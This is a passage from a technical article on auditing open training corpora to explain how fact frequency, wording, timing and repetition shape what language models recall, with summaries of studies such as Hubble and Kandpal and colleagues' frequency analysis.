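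Both learning and forgetting increased with frequency. The model forgot 5.2% of the most frequent facts, which appeared in more than 1,000 chunks, and learned 8% of the rarest, which appeared in 1 to 10. Forgetting may have increased partly because a model can forget only facts it has learned, and it learns more of the frequent ones. Still, a wrong answer at one checkpoint does not show that the model had never learned the fact, even if the fact was common in the text it had just processed.

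The wording of a mention may also matter. Among facts with more than ten chunks, those the model answered correctly had both entities explicitly named in a slightly higher share of training steps. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the model may learn less about the Buffalo Bills from a passage that says "the team" than from one that names them. Counting the two equally could overstate the model's exposure.

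### Dates

An auditor can sometimes use dates to show that a corpus lacks a fact, without searching it. The Pile's web pages and its copy of Wikipedia date from 2020 or earlier, so Pythia cannot have learned from the Pile who won an election in 2022. If it names the winner, it guessed or inferred the answer. Scheduled events are an exception, since a page from 2018 can give the host city of a later Olympics. The auditor also has to check the dates of any midtraining and post-training data, which may be more recent.

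The latest date in a corpus sets only an upper limit on how recent a model's knowledge can be, and its knowledge of a subject may be much older. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured the difference using monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They calculated each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to the words of a text, so the month with the lowest perplexity best matches what the model learned. Cheng and colleagues call that month the effective cutoff.

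For models trained on the Pile, the effective cutoff was March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. RedPajama's copy dates from March 2023, but the model trained on it matched versions of Wikipedia from around mid-2019.

Because both corpora are open, Cheng and colleagues could look for the reason. They searched for documents resembling each Wikipedia article and matched each one to the closest monthly version of that article. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text they found in RedPajama was from before 2023. Much of it came from web crawls, which include many old copies of Wikipedia pages. The software for removing duplicates had missed these copies because of small differences such as spacing. RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, left out Wikipedia's own site but still ended up with copies from other sites.

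Deduplication can make a model's knowledge older. In the standard Pile, the three copies of the 2020 Wikipedia outweigh the older versions from the web. The deduplicated Pile lacks this repetition, and the Pythia models trained on it had an earlier effective cutoff.

For a fact that changes, such as the name of a town's mayor, the auditor should search for the old answer as well as the new one. If three pages name the current mayor and 300 name the previous one, the corpus contains the current name, but a model that gives the previous name matches most of the relevant training text.

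Without the documents, researchers have to estimate cutoff dates from a model's answers. *LLMLagBench* (2025) does this by asking about events from successive weeks and looking for the point at which scores drop. Grok-4, a closed model from xAI, gave its cutoff as November 2023 but answered well about events up to late 2024. A model's statement about its cutoff is therefore poor evidence. A drop in scores is better, but it doesn't show whether an event was missing from the data or the model trained on it without learning it.

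### A protocol for labeling facts

An auditor can give each fact one of three labels: present, absent or undetermined. The steps below start with the cheapest checks.

1. **Write the fact out in full**, with the subject, the relation, the answer and the period in which it was true. The likely error is ambiguity. If Tarn Skerry has had two lighthouses, "the year it opened" has two right answers.
2. **List the text the run used**, including the shards, the number of passes, and the midtraining and post-training data. The likely error is to count the whole release as training text.
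3. **Compare dates.** If the fact arose after the latest document in every stage and nobody could have announced it in advance, label it absent and stop. The likely error is to trust the date of a dataset's release or a model's own account of its cutoff.
4. **Search widely.** Combine exact searches for names and aliases with a ranked search, and keep raising the number of documents until further ones add nothing. The likely error is to miss a paraphrase, a translation or an unusual spelling. To estimate how often this happens, write questions from randomly chosen documents and see whether the search finds those documents.
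5. **Read the candidates.** A language model can do most of the reading, but a person should check samples of what it accepts and what it rejects. The likely error is to accept a page that mentions the right names without stating the fact, perhaps because the judging model already knows the answer.
6. **Assign the label.** A fact is present if an accepted passage is in text that the run used. If the search rarely misses known facts and finds nothing in any stage of training, label the fact absent. Label it undetermined if the passage may lie in an unused shard, if the judges disagree, or if the pages only imply the answer. The likely error is to move undetermined facts into the absent group, which makes correct answers to them look like guesses.

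## How recall depends on how often a fact appeared

After labeling and counting facts, an auditor can compare the counts with a model's answers. On average, models answer questions about frequent facts far better than questions about rare ones. Showing that frequency causes the difference is harder, because frequent facts also differ from rare ones in other ways.

### Accuracy against the number of documents

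Kandpal and colleagues set the pattern for these studies. They grouped quiz questions by how many training documents mention both the subject and the answer (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and plotted each group's accuracy.

Kandpal and colleagues tested two families of models against the models' own training text. The GPT-Neo family, which includes GPT-J, ranges from 125 million to 20 billion parameters and was trained on the Pile. BLOOM, a multilingual family, ranges from 560 million to 176 billion parameters and was trained on the ROOTS corpus. For BLOOM, they searched the 490 gigabytes of ROOTS that are in English. Each prompt gave four sample questions with answers before the real question, and an answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one.

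The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when around ten documents mentioned both names, and over 55% when around 10,000 did. On questions with more than 100,000 such documents, it scored over four times as high as the smallest BLOOM model. The curves for Natural Questions have the same shape, and NanoKnow's counts for the larger nanochat models show a similar pattern.

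Accuracy also rises with the number of documents that mention either name alone, because famous names appear alongside many other names. A high count for Dante, for example, usually comes with a high count for Dante and Florence together. Among questions whose two names shared fewer than five documents, the count for either name alone no longer predicted accuracy. A model may therefore have been trained on many documents about a person and still miss a particular fact about them.

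### What else changes with frequency

The height of the Eiffel Tower appears in encyclopedias, guidebooks and school worksheets, in dozens of wordings, while the opening date of the Tarn Skerry lighthouse appears on one local-history page. If a model recalls only the first fact, the reason may be the number of documents, but it could also be the variety of wordings or the quality of the sources. The subject may also be easier, or the answer may be a famous name that the model would have guessed anyway.

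Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder. The people who wrote the answers for Natural Questions had the Wikipedia text in front of them, and they agreed with one another most often on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. GPT-Neo models showed the same trend when the prompt included the passage containing the answer. Questions about rare facts are, if anything, easier for readers who have the page, perhaps because pages about obscure subjects are short. Difficulty is therefore an unlikely explanation, but these tests don't address differences in wording or sources.

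They also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, then chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency group and deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any chosen question. This removed about 30% of the corpus. A second model, trained on the remaining documents, did much worse than the first on questions whose subject and answer had originally appeared together in many documents.

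This is good evidence that the deleted documents had taught the first model the answers. The evidence is much weaker for rare facts, because both models did badly on them and there was little accuracy to lose. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by looking only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but a comparison with untouched questions would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training. Deleting a document also removes its wording and source along with the fact, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

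### Retraining from a checkpoint

Training a model from scratch to test each hypothesis takes a lot of compute. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that takes less because it repeats only a short stretch of training. It requires a model with public checkpoints, its training data in the original order, and the saved state of the optimizer, the program that adjusts the parameters.

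The researcher first picks a checkpoint and a set of test questions that show the behavior of interest, such as questions about facts the model has just learned. The researcher then searches the text processed since the previous checkpoint for documents that might be responsible, edits or replaces them, and retrains from the previous checkpoint on the altered text. Everything else stays the same, so comparing the retrained model with the original checkpoint shows the effect of the edit.

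Nadkarni and colleagues applied this to the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, using simple facts such as "The capital city of France is Paris". They counted a fact as learned at the first checkpoint where the model got it right, provided the model kept getting it right until a set later point. They ran each version five times.

In one test, they replaced the documents that mentioned both the subject and the object of a newly learned fact, which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents in that stretch. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would score by always giving the most common answer for that type of fact. In a harsher test, they replaced every document that mentioned either name, 17% to 44% of the total, and this eliminated the learning completely. Accuracy on all other facts, a comparison missing from the C4 experiment, barely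 changed in either test.

They also did the reverse, moving documents that mentioned both names from the next stretch of training to an earlier point. The model then learned many, but not all, of the facts early.

Documents that mention both names help a model learn a fact, but much of the learning still happens without the most recent ones. The simplest explanation is that the model had already seen other mentions in the hundreds or thousands of batches before the edited stretch. A fact that is nearly learned may need only a little more training. The model might also connect the two names through a third, or learn from a passage that uses a name the search missed. Removing every mention of either name blocks most of these routes at once, so this harsher test can't show which one the model used.

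Science and general-knowledge questions often have no pair of names to search for. For these, Nadkarni and colleagues ranked documents by similarity to the question and its answer, and replaced the top 1,000 for each question. They compared BM25, the keyword formula that NanoKnow also uses, with DPR, which uses a neural network to compare texts by meaning. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on newly learned items fell from 90% to 48% with BM25 and to 59% with DPR. BM25 produced the larger drop on all three question sets and at both model sizes, which is encouraging for auditors who rely on keyword search.

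Repeating the same training on the same text gave slightly different models, which Nadkarni and colleagues attribute to the way the work is spread across processors. On the science and general-knowledge questions that counted as newly learned, the repeated runs scored only 78% to 90%, even though the text had not been edited. If an auditor deletes a page, retrains once and finds that the model no longer knows a fact, the cause may be this variation between runs rather than the deletion.

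All these edits also came early in training, when the models were learning quickly. Removing a few documents near the end of training might have a smaller effect, or a larger one if the fact appears rarely in the rest of the training data.

### Would a larger model know the rare facts?

Kandpal and colleagues also asked how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts. They took the Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted BLOOM's accuracy on them against the logarithm of model size. The points fell almost on a straight line (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit). By extending the line, they estimated that BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match human annotators or a strong system trained for the task. That is more than five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. They give a lower figure of 10¹⁵ in their introduction,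 and the estimate varies with the models and questions used.

Later work supports the trend more strongly than the number. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, with answers that a model can't work out, such as the year an institution was founded. Across 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.91). Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although small models have improved rapidly at reasoning. The reported fit is probably slightly too good, because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong.

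Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored the references from 0 to 1 for being real, accurate and relevant. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the best fit was

score = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, along a curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores. According to its coefficients, having ten times as many works on a topic raises the score about as much as doubling the size of the model.

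DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works. It scored 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the second topic, though the rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both figures are tens of thousands of times smaller than 10¹⁸.

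The two estimates measure different things. A model asked for any ten references can choose the ones it recalls best, whereas a model answering a quiz question must recall one particular fact. The shape of the curve may also explain part of the gap. Li, like Smith and colleagues, expects accuracy at a given level of obscurity to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. If BLOOM was still on the flat lower part of that curve for rare facts, a straight line through its scores would rise too slowly and greatly overestimate the size needed. BLOOM also divided its capacity among many languages.

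Both later studies estimated frequency from the number of publications or web pages on a subject. They didn't count occurrences in the models' training data, most of which is private. An open corpus would allow the same test with actual counts, but only on the much smaller models whose training data is open.

Supplying a document is still the easier way to improve accuracy on rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues used a keyword search of Wikipedia to find three paragraphs to add to each prompt. This raised GPT-Neo's accuracy on facts of every frequency, and most on rare ones.

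### How much each mention adds

Two models with the same overall score can differ in how many mentions they need to learn a fact. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) measured this by training eight models on the same text, about five billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The models had four designs, each in a small version of around 200 million parameters and a medium version of around 400 million.

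Christoph and colleagues took their questions from BEAR, a test of simple facts. To test whether a model knows Uganda's capital, BEAR compares the sentence "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" with versions that name other cities. The version the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. They counted a fact each time its subject and object, or aliases of them, appeared in the same sentence. This is stricter than counting every document that contains both, but it misses facts spread over two sentences and still counts sentences that mention both names for another reason.

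Their first measure is an average that favors rare facts. They sort the facts into groups by frequency, find the model's accuracy in each group, and give each group the weight

w = e^(−0.05 × l)

where l is the lowest frequency in the group. A group that starts at 1 mention has a weight of 0.95, one that starts at 8 has 0.67 and one that starts at 64 has 0.04. Facts with no mentions have no weight. The measure is the sum of each accuracy times its weight, divided by the sum of the weights.

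The second measure fits a curve to the chance that a model gets a fact right after x mentions:

F(x) = 1 − (L₀ + x₀ / (1 + x)^α)

L₀ is the error rate that remains however often a fact appears, and x₀ sets the error rate for facts with no counted mentions. Both are the same for all the models, but each model has its own α, and a higher α means it learns more from each mention. The best fit gave L₀ = 0 and x₀ = 0.88, so the curve starts at 12% recall for facts with no counted mentions, which allows for lucky guesses and mentions the count missed. The table gives the formula's values for the models with the lowest and highest α.

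| Mentions | Small GPT-2 (α = 0.084) | Medium Llama (α = 0.120) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 40% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 62% |

The curve underestimates recall of frequent facts. On facts with at least 1,024 mentions, the small GPT-2 model scored 83% and the medium Llama model 85%, well above what the formula gives even for 100,000 mentions. Judging from the published averages, such facts make up only about 3% of BEAR, so they had little influence on the fit. In practice, α describes how well a model learns rare and moderately common facts.

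In each of the four designs, the medium model beat the small one on both measures, and Llama did best at both sizes. The medium models' advantage came from the rarer facts. Among facts with at least 1,024 mentions, the small Llama model scored higher than the medium one, 89% to 85%.

Christoph and colleagues also scored the models on two sets of 1,000 facts, one mostly rare and the other mostly common. Plain accuracy changed a great deal between the sets, the weighted average changed less, and α changed least. Comparing models by α therefore depends less on which facts are in the test. But the method assumes that rare and common facts are equally hard apart from their frequency, so it counts any difference in wording or sources as an effect of frequency.

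### The same fact in the other direction

Counting the documents that contain two names treats "A is married to B" and "B is married to A" as the same fact, but models often don't. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which accepted that Diego Maradona, the footballer, has a sibling named Raul Maradona, but not that Raul Maradona has a sibling named Diego Maradona.

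He and colleagues tested four relations that hold in both directions: marriage, siblings, shared borders and twinned towns. They counted how often each name and its aliases appeared in Dolma, then asked the models yes-or-no questions with the names in each order. They considered a fact recognized if the model's answer was yes for any of up to 36 combinations of the two people's or places' names.

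The largest gap was for marriage. In 1,005 couples, one partner's name appeared at least 100,000 times in Dolma and the other's fewer than 1,000. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model recognized 71% of these marriages when the question began with the more common name and 45% when it began with the rarer one. When both names were common, it recognized 67% in either order. For shared borders, the model recognized only about 14% of the pairs with the most unequal name counts, in either order.

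The same documents mention both partners whichever name comes first in the question, so a co-occurrence count can't explain the gap. He and colleagues suggest that writers usually make the more famous person the subject of a sentence. A biography of a film star may state that she married a dentist, while few texts start with the dentist. The model would then have been trained more often to predict the obscure name from the famous one. Counting how often each order appears in Dolma would test this directly, but they did not do so.

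The study has two limitations. First, every statement in the test was true, so a model that tends to answer yes whenever a question starts with a famous name would produce the same gap even if it had learned none of the marriages. Including false pairings, with a famous person matched to the wrong spouse, would help rule this out. Second, the counts came from Dolma 1.7, whereas OLMo 2 was trained mainly on a later corpus, OLMo-mix-1124. Few names are likely to move from under 1,000 mentions to over 100,000 between the two, but a study of finer differences would need counts from the corpus the model was trained on.

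In Ai2's *Olmo and equivalent facts* (2025), Yuan He, who led the study, argues that the results reveal gaps in how models reason about meaning. Auditors should therefore ask about a fact in both directions before deciding that a model doesn't know it.

### Choosing the more familiar name

A model can also use frequency to answer correctly without knowing the fact. When asked whether China or Luxembourg is larger, a model that always picks the name that appears more often in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus will be right, because China appears 441 million times and Luxembourg 6.8 million. Larger countries tend to be mentioned more, but the rule fails for France and Brazil because France is mentioned more often than Brazil, which is far larger.

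Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison in Language Models*, tracked how models learn to answer such questions. At each checkpoint, they tried to predict the model's choices from which name had appeared more often in training so far, which came first in the question, and which was the right answer. They then left out each factor in turn and took the one whose absence worsened the predictions most as their best guide to what the model was doing.

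They first trained models of 163 million parameters on natural text mixed with sentences that state the correct comparison. When these sentences made up 0.1% of the mix, the models started by choosing the more frequent name, then favored one position in the question, and finally began choosing the right answer. With 0.01% or none, they never got past the second of these stages, and with 1% they skipped it.

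Next, Chan and colleagues selected training text in which all countries appeared about equally often. The first phase became much weaker, and the models learned the correct comparison sooner. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the data and saw the behavior change. But text chosen this way also covers different subjects, which could explain some of the effect. As they point out, it may contain less about American politics and more about fruit in Madagascar.

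The same order of phases appeared in OLMo 2, which was trained on ordinary text. The 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models never learned to compare the areas of countries correctly. The 13-billion-parameter model began to do so after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. At the earliest checkpoint of the largest model, frequency was the best predictor for 15 of 18 types of question. These included eight of the nine types that ask for the smaller or lesser of two things, for which the more familiar name is usually the wrong answer.

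Asking for the smaller country as well as the larger one is therefore an easy way to check whether a model is comparing areas or just choosing familiar names. The preference for familiar names never disappeared entirely in the small models. Even late in training, they were more accurate when the right answer was also the more frequent name.

### Drug names

A model can also infer an answer from part of a name. Many drug names end in a standard suffix that indicates the type of drug, such as "-cillin" for a group of antibiotics. A model can use the suffix to describe a drug plausibly even if it has never processed any text about that drug. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 trained to follow instructions does this, using 653 real drugs.

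For each drug, they measured the probability that the model gave to the right description of the real name. They then replaced the first part of the name, the standard part (usually the ending) or both with meaningless syllables, and measured again. "Dimicillin", for example, keeps the ending of ampicillin but is not a drug. The share of the model's response that comes from the standard part is

(p with only the standard part real − p with neither part real) / (p for the real name − p with neither part real)

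If the probabilities were 0.65, 0.30 and 0.80, the share would be 0.35 / 0.50, or 70%. Mo and colleagues calculated a similar share for the rest of the name and attributed the remainder to the model recognizing the whole name. They did this for multiple-choice questions about what a drug is and for open questions about its use, where they measured whether the model treated the drug as real.

| Main source of the response | Multiple choice | Open questions |
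|---|---|---|
| No reliable difference from an invented name | 384 drugs | 334 drugs |
| Standard part of the name | 120 | 80 |
| Whole name | 115 | 172 |
| Other part of the name, or a mixture | 34 | 67 |

In *When a model reads a drug's class from its name—not its knowledge* (2026), Ai2 puts 51% to 59% of the drugs in the first row and concludes that the model showed no real sign of knowing them. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the row also includes drugs for which the difference was sometimes large but varied too much between invented names.

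The researchers counted the drugs' names in the training corpus with infini-gram. According to Ai2, the rarer a drug was, the more the model relied on the standard part of its name. The evidence for this is modest. The correlation between frequency and that reliance was −0.21 (on a scale from −1 to 1) in the multiple-choice test and close to zero in the open questions. Recognition of the whole name rose with frequency in both tests, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.19. These figures exclude the drugs in the first row, so it's unclear from them whether the drugs the model seemed not to know were also the rarest.

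An ordinary test would hardly reveal that the model identified some drugs mainly by the standard part of their names. When it had to choose a description, it was right for 74% of these drugs and 76% of those it recognized by the whole name. The difference appeared in its written answers. When asked about antazoline, an antihistamine, it described how naphazoline works, a different drug with the same ending. An auditor can look for this kind of error by counting how often the corpus mentions both the drug and others with the same ending, and by asking the model about an invented name such as dimicillin.

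## Separating memorized text from generalization

A high count in the corpus means a model had many chances to learn something, but doesn't show what it learned. After training on forty copies of a page about the Tarn Skerry lighthouse, a model may be able to recite the page. It may have learned the opening date and be able to give it however the question is worded. Or it may have learned only that lighthouses and years in the 1880s tend to appear together. Researchers call all three memorization, but each needs its own test.

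### Three meanings of memorization

| What the model learned | Test | Role of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| A passage, word for word | Supply the first 50 tokens or so and check whether the model continues with the exact text | Confirms that the passage was in the training data |
| A fact, whatever the wording | Ask for the fact in new wordings and in both directions | Confirms that the wordings are new, though anyone can ask the questions without it |
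| How often words appear together | Compare the model's probabilities for many answers with how often those answers appear alongside the words of the question | Supplies the counts, so the test is impossible without it or a similar corpus |

*Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) ran the word-for-word test on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. The model reproduced 634 of 6,831 candidates, selected from 10 million sentences in Dolma, when it had to generate the text itself. The paper also tested Llama 2, whose training data are private, using the public corpus SlimPajama as a stand-in. Llama 2 may well have trained on the SlimPajama passages it reproduced, but only the OLMo matches are confirmed training text.

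Even when a model's output matches a passage in its training corpus, the model may not have memorized that passage. A capable model can continue a multiplication table, for example, whether or not it trained on that particular copy. The best control is a second model trained on the same data without the passage.

### Hubble's inserted texts

Passages that appear hundreds of times in an ordinary corpus are often unusual in other ways, such as being famous or very simple. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted chosen texts into a corpus a set number of times and trained models on the result, to separate the effect of repetition from the effects of these other traits.

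Their eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of text (100 billion and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the corpus. The standard models trained on ordinary web text from DCLM-baseline. The perturbed models trained on the same text with the insertions, which fall into three groups:

- passages from books and Wikipedia, and sentences that have a paraphrase the model never trained on
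- biographies of invented people, extracts from court records, and chats
- questions and answers from benchmarks

Wei and colleagues assigned each item at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times (some small sets used fewer levels). To keep these counts accurate, they used infini-gram to find web documents that already contained the longer items and removed 7,540 of those documents. They placed each copy between two ordinary documents and never split it across training sequences. The insertions totaled about 80 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

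The table gives one of the measures for models trained on 500 billion tokens. Each value is the chance that a model assigns a higher average probability to a random inserted text than to a random text of the same kind that was left out. A value of 0.5 means the two texts are equally likely to get the higher probability, and 1 means the inserted text always gets it. The passages come from little-read books.

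| Copies | Book passages, 1B model | Book passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The standard 8-billion-parameter model, whose training data included none of these texts, scored between 0.49 and 0.55 on the same comparisons. So by this measure, a single copy had almost no detectable effect on either perturbed model. The larger model needed about a quarter as many copies as the smaller one to reach a similar score.

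The number of copies needed to detect an effect varies with the test. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised its probability. When Wei and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens and looked for an exact match with the next 100, they found no effect below 16 copies. With the same amount of training text, one copy was enough to raise accuracy on some of the inserted test questions. Wei and colleagues treat all their results as lower bounds, because a model may have memorized something that none of the tests detect.

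### The same number of copies in a larger corpus

On nearly every test, additional copies of a text increased memorization less in the models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on fewer. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. For example, a biography that appears 16 times in each corpus makes up a smaller share of the larger one.

| | 100 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
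| Training updates | 48,000 | 238,500 |
| Average gap between copies | 3,000 updates | About 14,900 updates |
| Text between copies | About 6 billion tokens | About 31 billion tokens |

In the larger corpus, the model processes five times as much other text between copies of the biography, and each update on that text can weaken what the model learned from the biography. The larger corpus would need about 80 copies to keep the same gap between them.

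Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. Their comparison of two corpus sizes shows that more surrounding text weakens memorization, but it doesn't establish that a corpus five times larger requires exactly five times as many copies for equal memorization. Their data allow a rough check, because 64 copies in the larger corpus are about 3,700 updates apart, close to the gap for 16 copies in the smaller one. If only relative frequency mattered, the models should memorize both sets of texts about equally well.

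An auditor should report both how many copies of a text a corpus contains and the size of the corpus. If memorability still depends on the ratio of the two at much larger scales, a text would need almost 1,000 copies in Olmo 3's 6-trillion-token mix to be as memorable as one with 16 copies in a 100-billion-token corpus.

### Forgetting early text

Memorization also depends on when the copies appear in training. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, inserting the texts only during one half or one quarter of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization of them. When they all came in the last quarter, the model memorized more than the one whose copies were spread throughout training.

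Memorization of the early texts declined even though they were not rare. A text with 256 copies in the first quarter of training appeared about once every 47 updates, then not at all for the remaining 36,000. Checkpoints saved every 2,000 updates show that memorization of Wikipedia passages and paraphrased sentences with 256 copies rose while the copies were still appearing, peaked when they stopped, and then faded.

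An auditor studying memorization should count the copies of a text and also find out when they appeared in training, for example with Merullo and colleagues' batch search. Text from midtraining may be easier to recall than text from early pretraining because the model saw it later, although the Hubble models had only one stage of training and so don't test this directly. Wei and colleagues suggest that developers could protect private information by training on more text overall and placing sensitive documents early.

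### Reciting a biography and knowing the person

The invented biographies can separate all three kinds of memorization. Each one gives a person's nationality, birthplace, university, date of birth, email address, occupation and a long random identifier. Slides for a conference talk on Hubble (Jia, Neiswanger and colleagues, 2026) show the start of one about Philip Kivikko, who comes from Finland and was born in Kitee.

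Even the standard models, which had never trained on the biographies, could sometimes give the right nationality from a name alone. They must have guessed from which names usually go with which countries, and the guess was often good because Wei and colleagues had drawn the names from real-world data for each nationality.

A random identifier can't be guessed, so a model that produces one must have memorized it. The perturbed models could produce the identifier when the prompt contained the whole biography up to that point, but when the prompt gave only the person's name, they continued with a general remark. They had memorized the identifier as the end of a particular text but couldn't retrieve it as a fact about the person. An auditor who prompted them only with the name would wrongly conclude that they hadn't memorized the identifier.

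Wei and colleagues then tested whether varied wording helps. They had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite each biography as many times as it would appear in the training data, and trained new models on the rewritten versions. When the prompt supplied the rest of the original biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies always chose the correct missing detail, and the one trained on rewrites did so 89% of the time. When the prompt supplied only the name, the model trained on rewrites did better than the one trained on exact copies, provided the biography had appeared many times.

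This helps answer a question that Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment left open. When the number of appearances was held constant, repeating the exact text favored recitation, while varying the wording favored recall from the name. The benefit of varied wording depended on model size and the type of test. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on rewrites could not write out the details from a name.

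Paid online workers had written the chats while playing assigned characters. Wei and colleagues inserted the conversations into the training data without the character descriptions, then tested whether a model could match descriptions with usernames. Given a description and ten usernames, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens picked the right username up to 34% of the time for chats that had appeared 64 times, compared with 10% by chance. Given a username and ten descriptions, it did little better than chance. As with the marriages that He and colleagues studied, an association may show up when a model is questioned in one direction but not in the other.

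### Probabilities that follow the corpus

Most answers to quiz questions are too short for a word-for-word test to be good evidence of memorization. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades et al., 2024) proposed a broader measure, distributional memorization, which tests whether a model gives high probabilities to the answers that its corpus most often pairs with the words of the question.

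The method starts with a set of questions and correct answers and splits both into short phrases of n words, except for answers to quiz questions, which stay whole. A neural network then compares the phrases by meaning, and the method keeps each pair of question and answer phrases that are similar enough. In a translation task, a pair might be a French phrase and its English equivalent.

Next, they count how often each pair appears together in the corpus and calculate

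P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents containing both phrases / occurrences of the question phrase

A task-gram language model estimates the probability of one phrase given another by dividing the number of documents that contain both by the number of times the given phrase occurs. If "Tarn Skerry lighthouse" occurs 40 times and 10 documents contain both that phrase and "1884", the probability is 10/40, or 0.25. Because the numerator counts documents and the denominator counts occurrences, a page that repeats the lighthouse's name thirty times adds thirty to the denominator and at most one to the numerator. The result is therefore too low for names that writers tend to repeat.

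Finally, they take the probability that the language model itself assigns to each answer phrase, given the question and any earlier part of the correct answer. They rank all the pairs by each of the two probabilities and calculate the Spearman correlation between the rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

Wang and colleagues applied this to Pythia models and the Pile, after checking that the Pile shared no long runs of text with the test questions.

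| Task | Highest correlation | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | Above 0.35 | Rises |
| MMLU, knowledge questions | Above 0.25 | Falls |
| MMLU, reasoning questions | Weaker than for knowledge questions when n = 3, similar when n = 5 | Falls |
| WMT (translation) | Not significant | Larger models write more phrase pairs that never occur in the Pile |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Not significant | The rankings disagree more |

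The effect is probably strongest for quiz questions because the answer is usually a fixed name that appears near the question's words in many documents. Translation requires combining words into sentences that may never have been written before, and a mathematics problem has its own numbers. Translation scores still rose with the number of matching phrase pairs in the Pile. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models learn a skill from related text and then apply it across languages.

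This is an early result, and the measure has a serious weakness. Wang and colleagues define generalization as the opposite of distributional memorization, so any model with a low correlation counts as generalizing, even one that assigns probabilities at random. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so their low correlation there may reflect failure more than reasoning. OLMo, the only other family tested on GSM8K, scored about as badly. The positive correlations could also be partly due to length, since longer phrases tend to be rarer in a corpus and models tend to assign them lower probabilities.

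Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the prompt's instructions to be either more or less similar to the training data. OLMo answered 36.4% of the TriviaQA questions correctly with the more similar instructions and 29.8% with the less similar ones. On GSM8K, every model did better with the less similar instructions, but only by 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points.

Later studies have used parts of this approach. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses a simpler version of the measure, which predicts each token from the longest preceding run of text that occurs in the corpus and doesn't count phrase pairs. This choice matters because Wang and colleagues found that on TriviaQA, the correlation based on the simpler measure fell as models grew, while the one based on phrase pairs rose.

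*On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares models' predictions of the next word in a sentence with counts of five-word sequences in Wikipedia. The correlation was 0.48 for the language models and 0.18 for people completing the same sentences. It was weaker for Pythia models trained on the deduplicated Pile than for those trained on the standard Pile, likely because the standard Pile contains three copies of Wikipedia.

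Chan and colleagues provide the closest evidence from a newer open model. They found that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's answers first followed the frequency of countries' names, and that the model later learned to compare the countries' areas. A fuller test would repeat all four of Wang and colleagues' tasks on a model such as Olmo 3, whose training included text chosen to improve its mathematics.

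### Reused phrases in books

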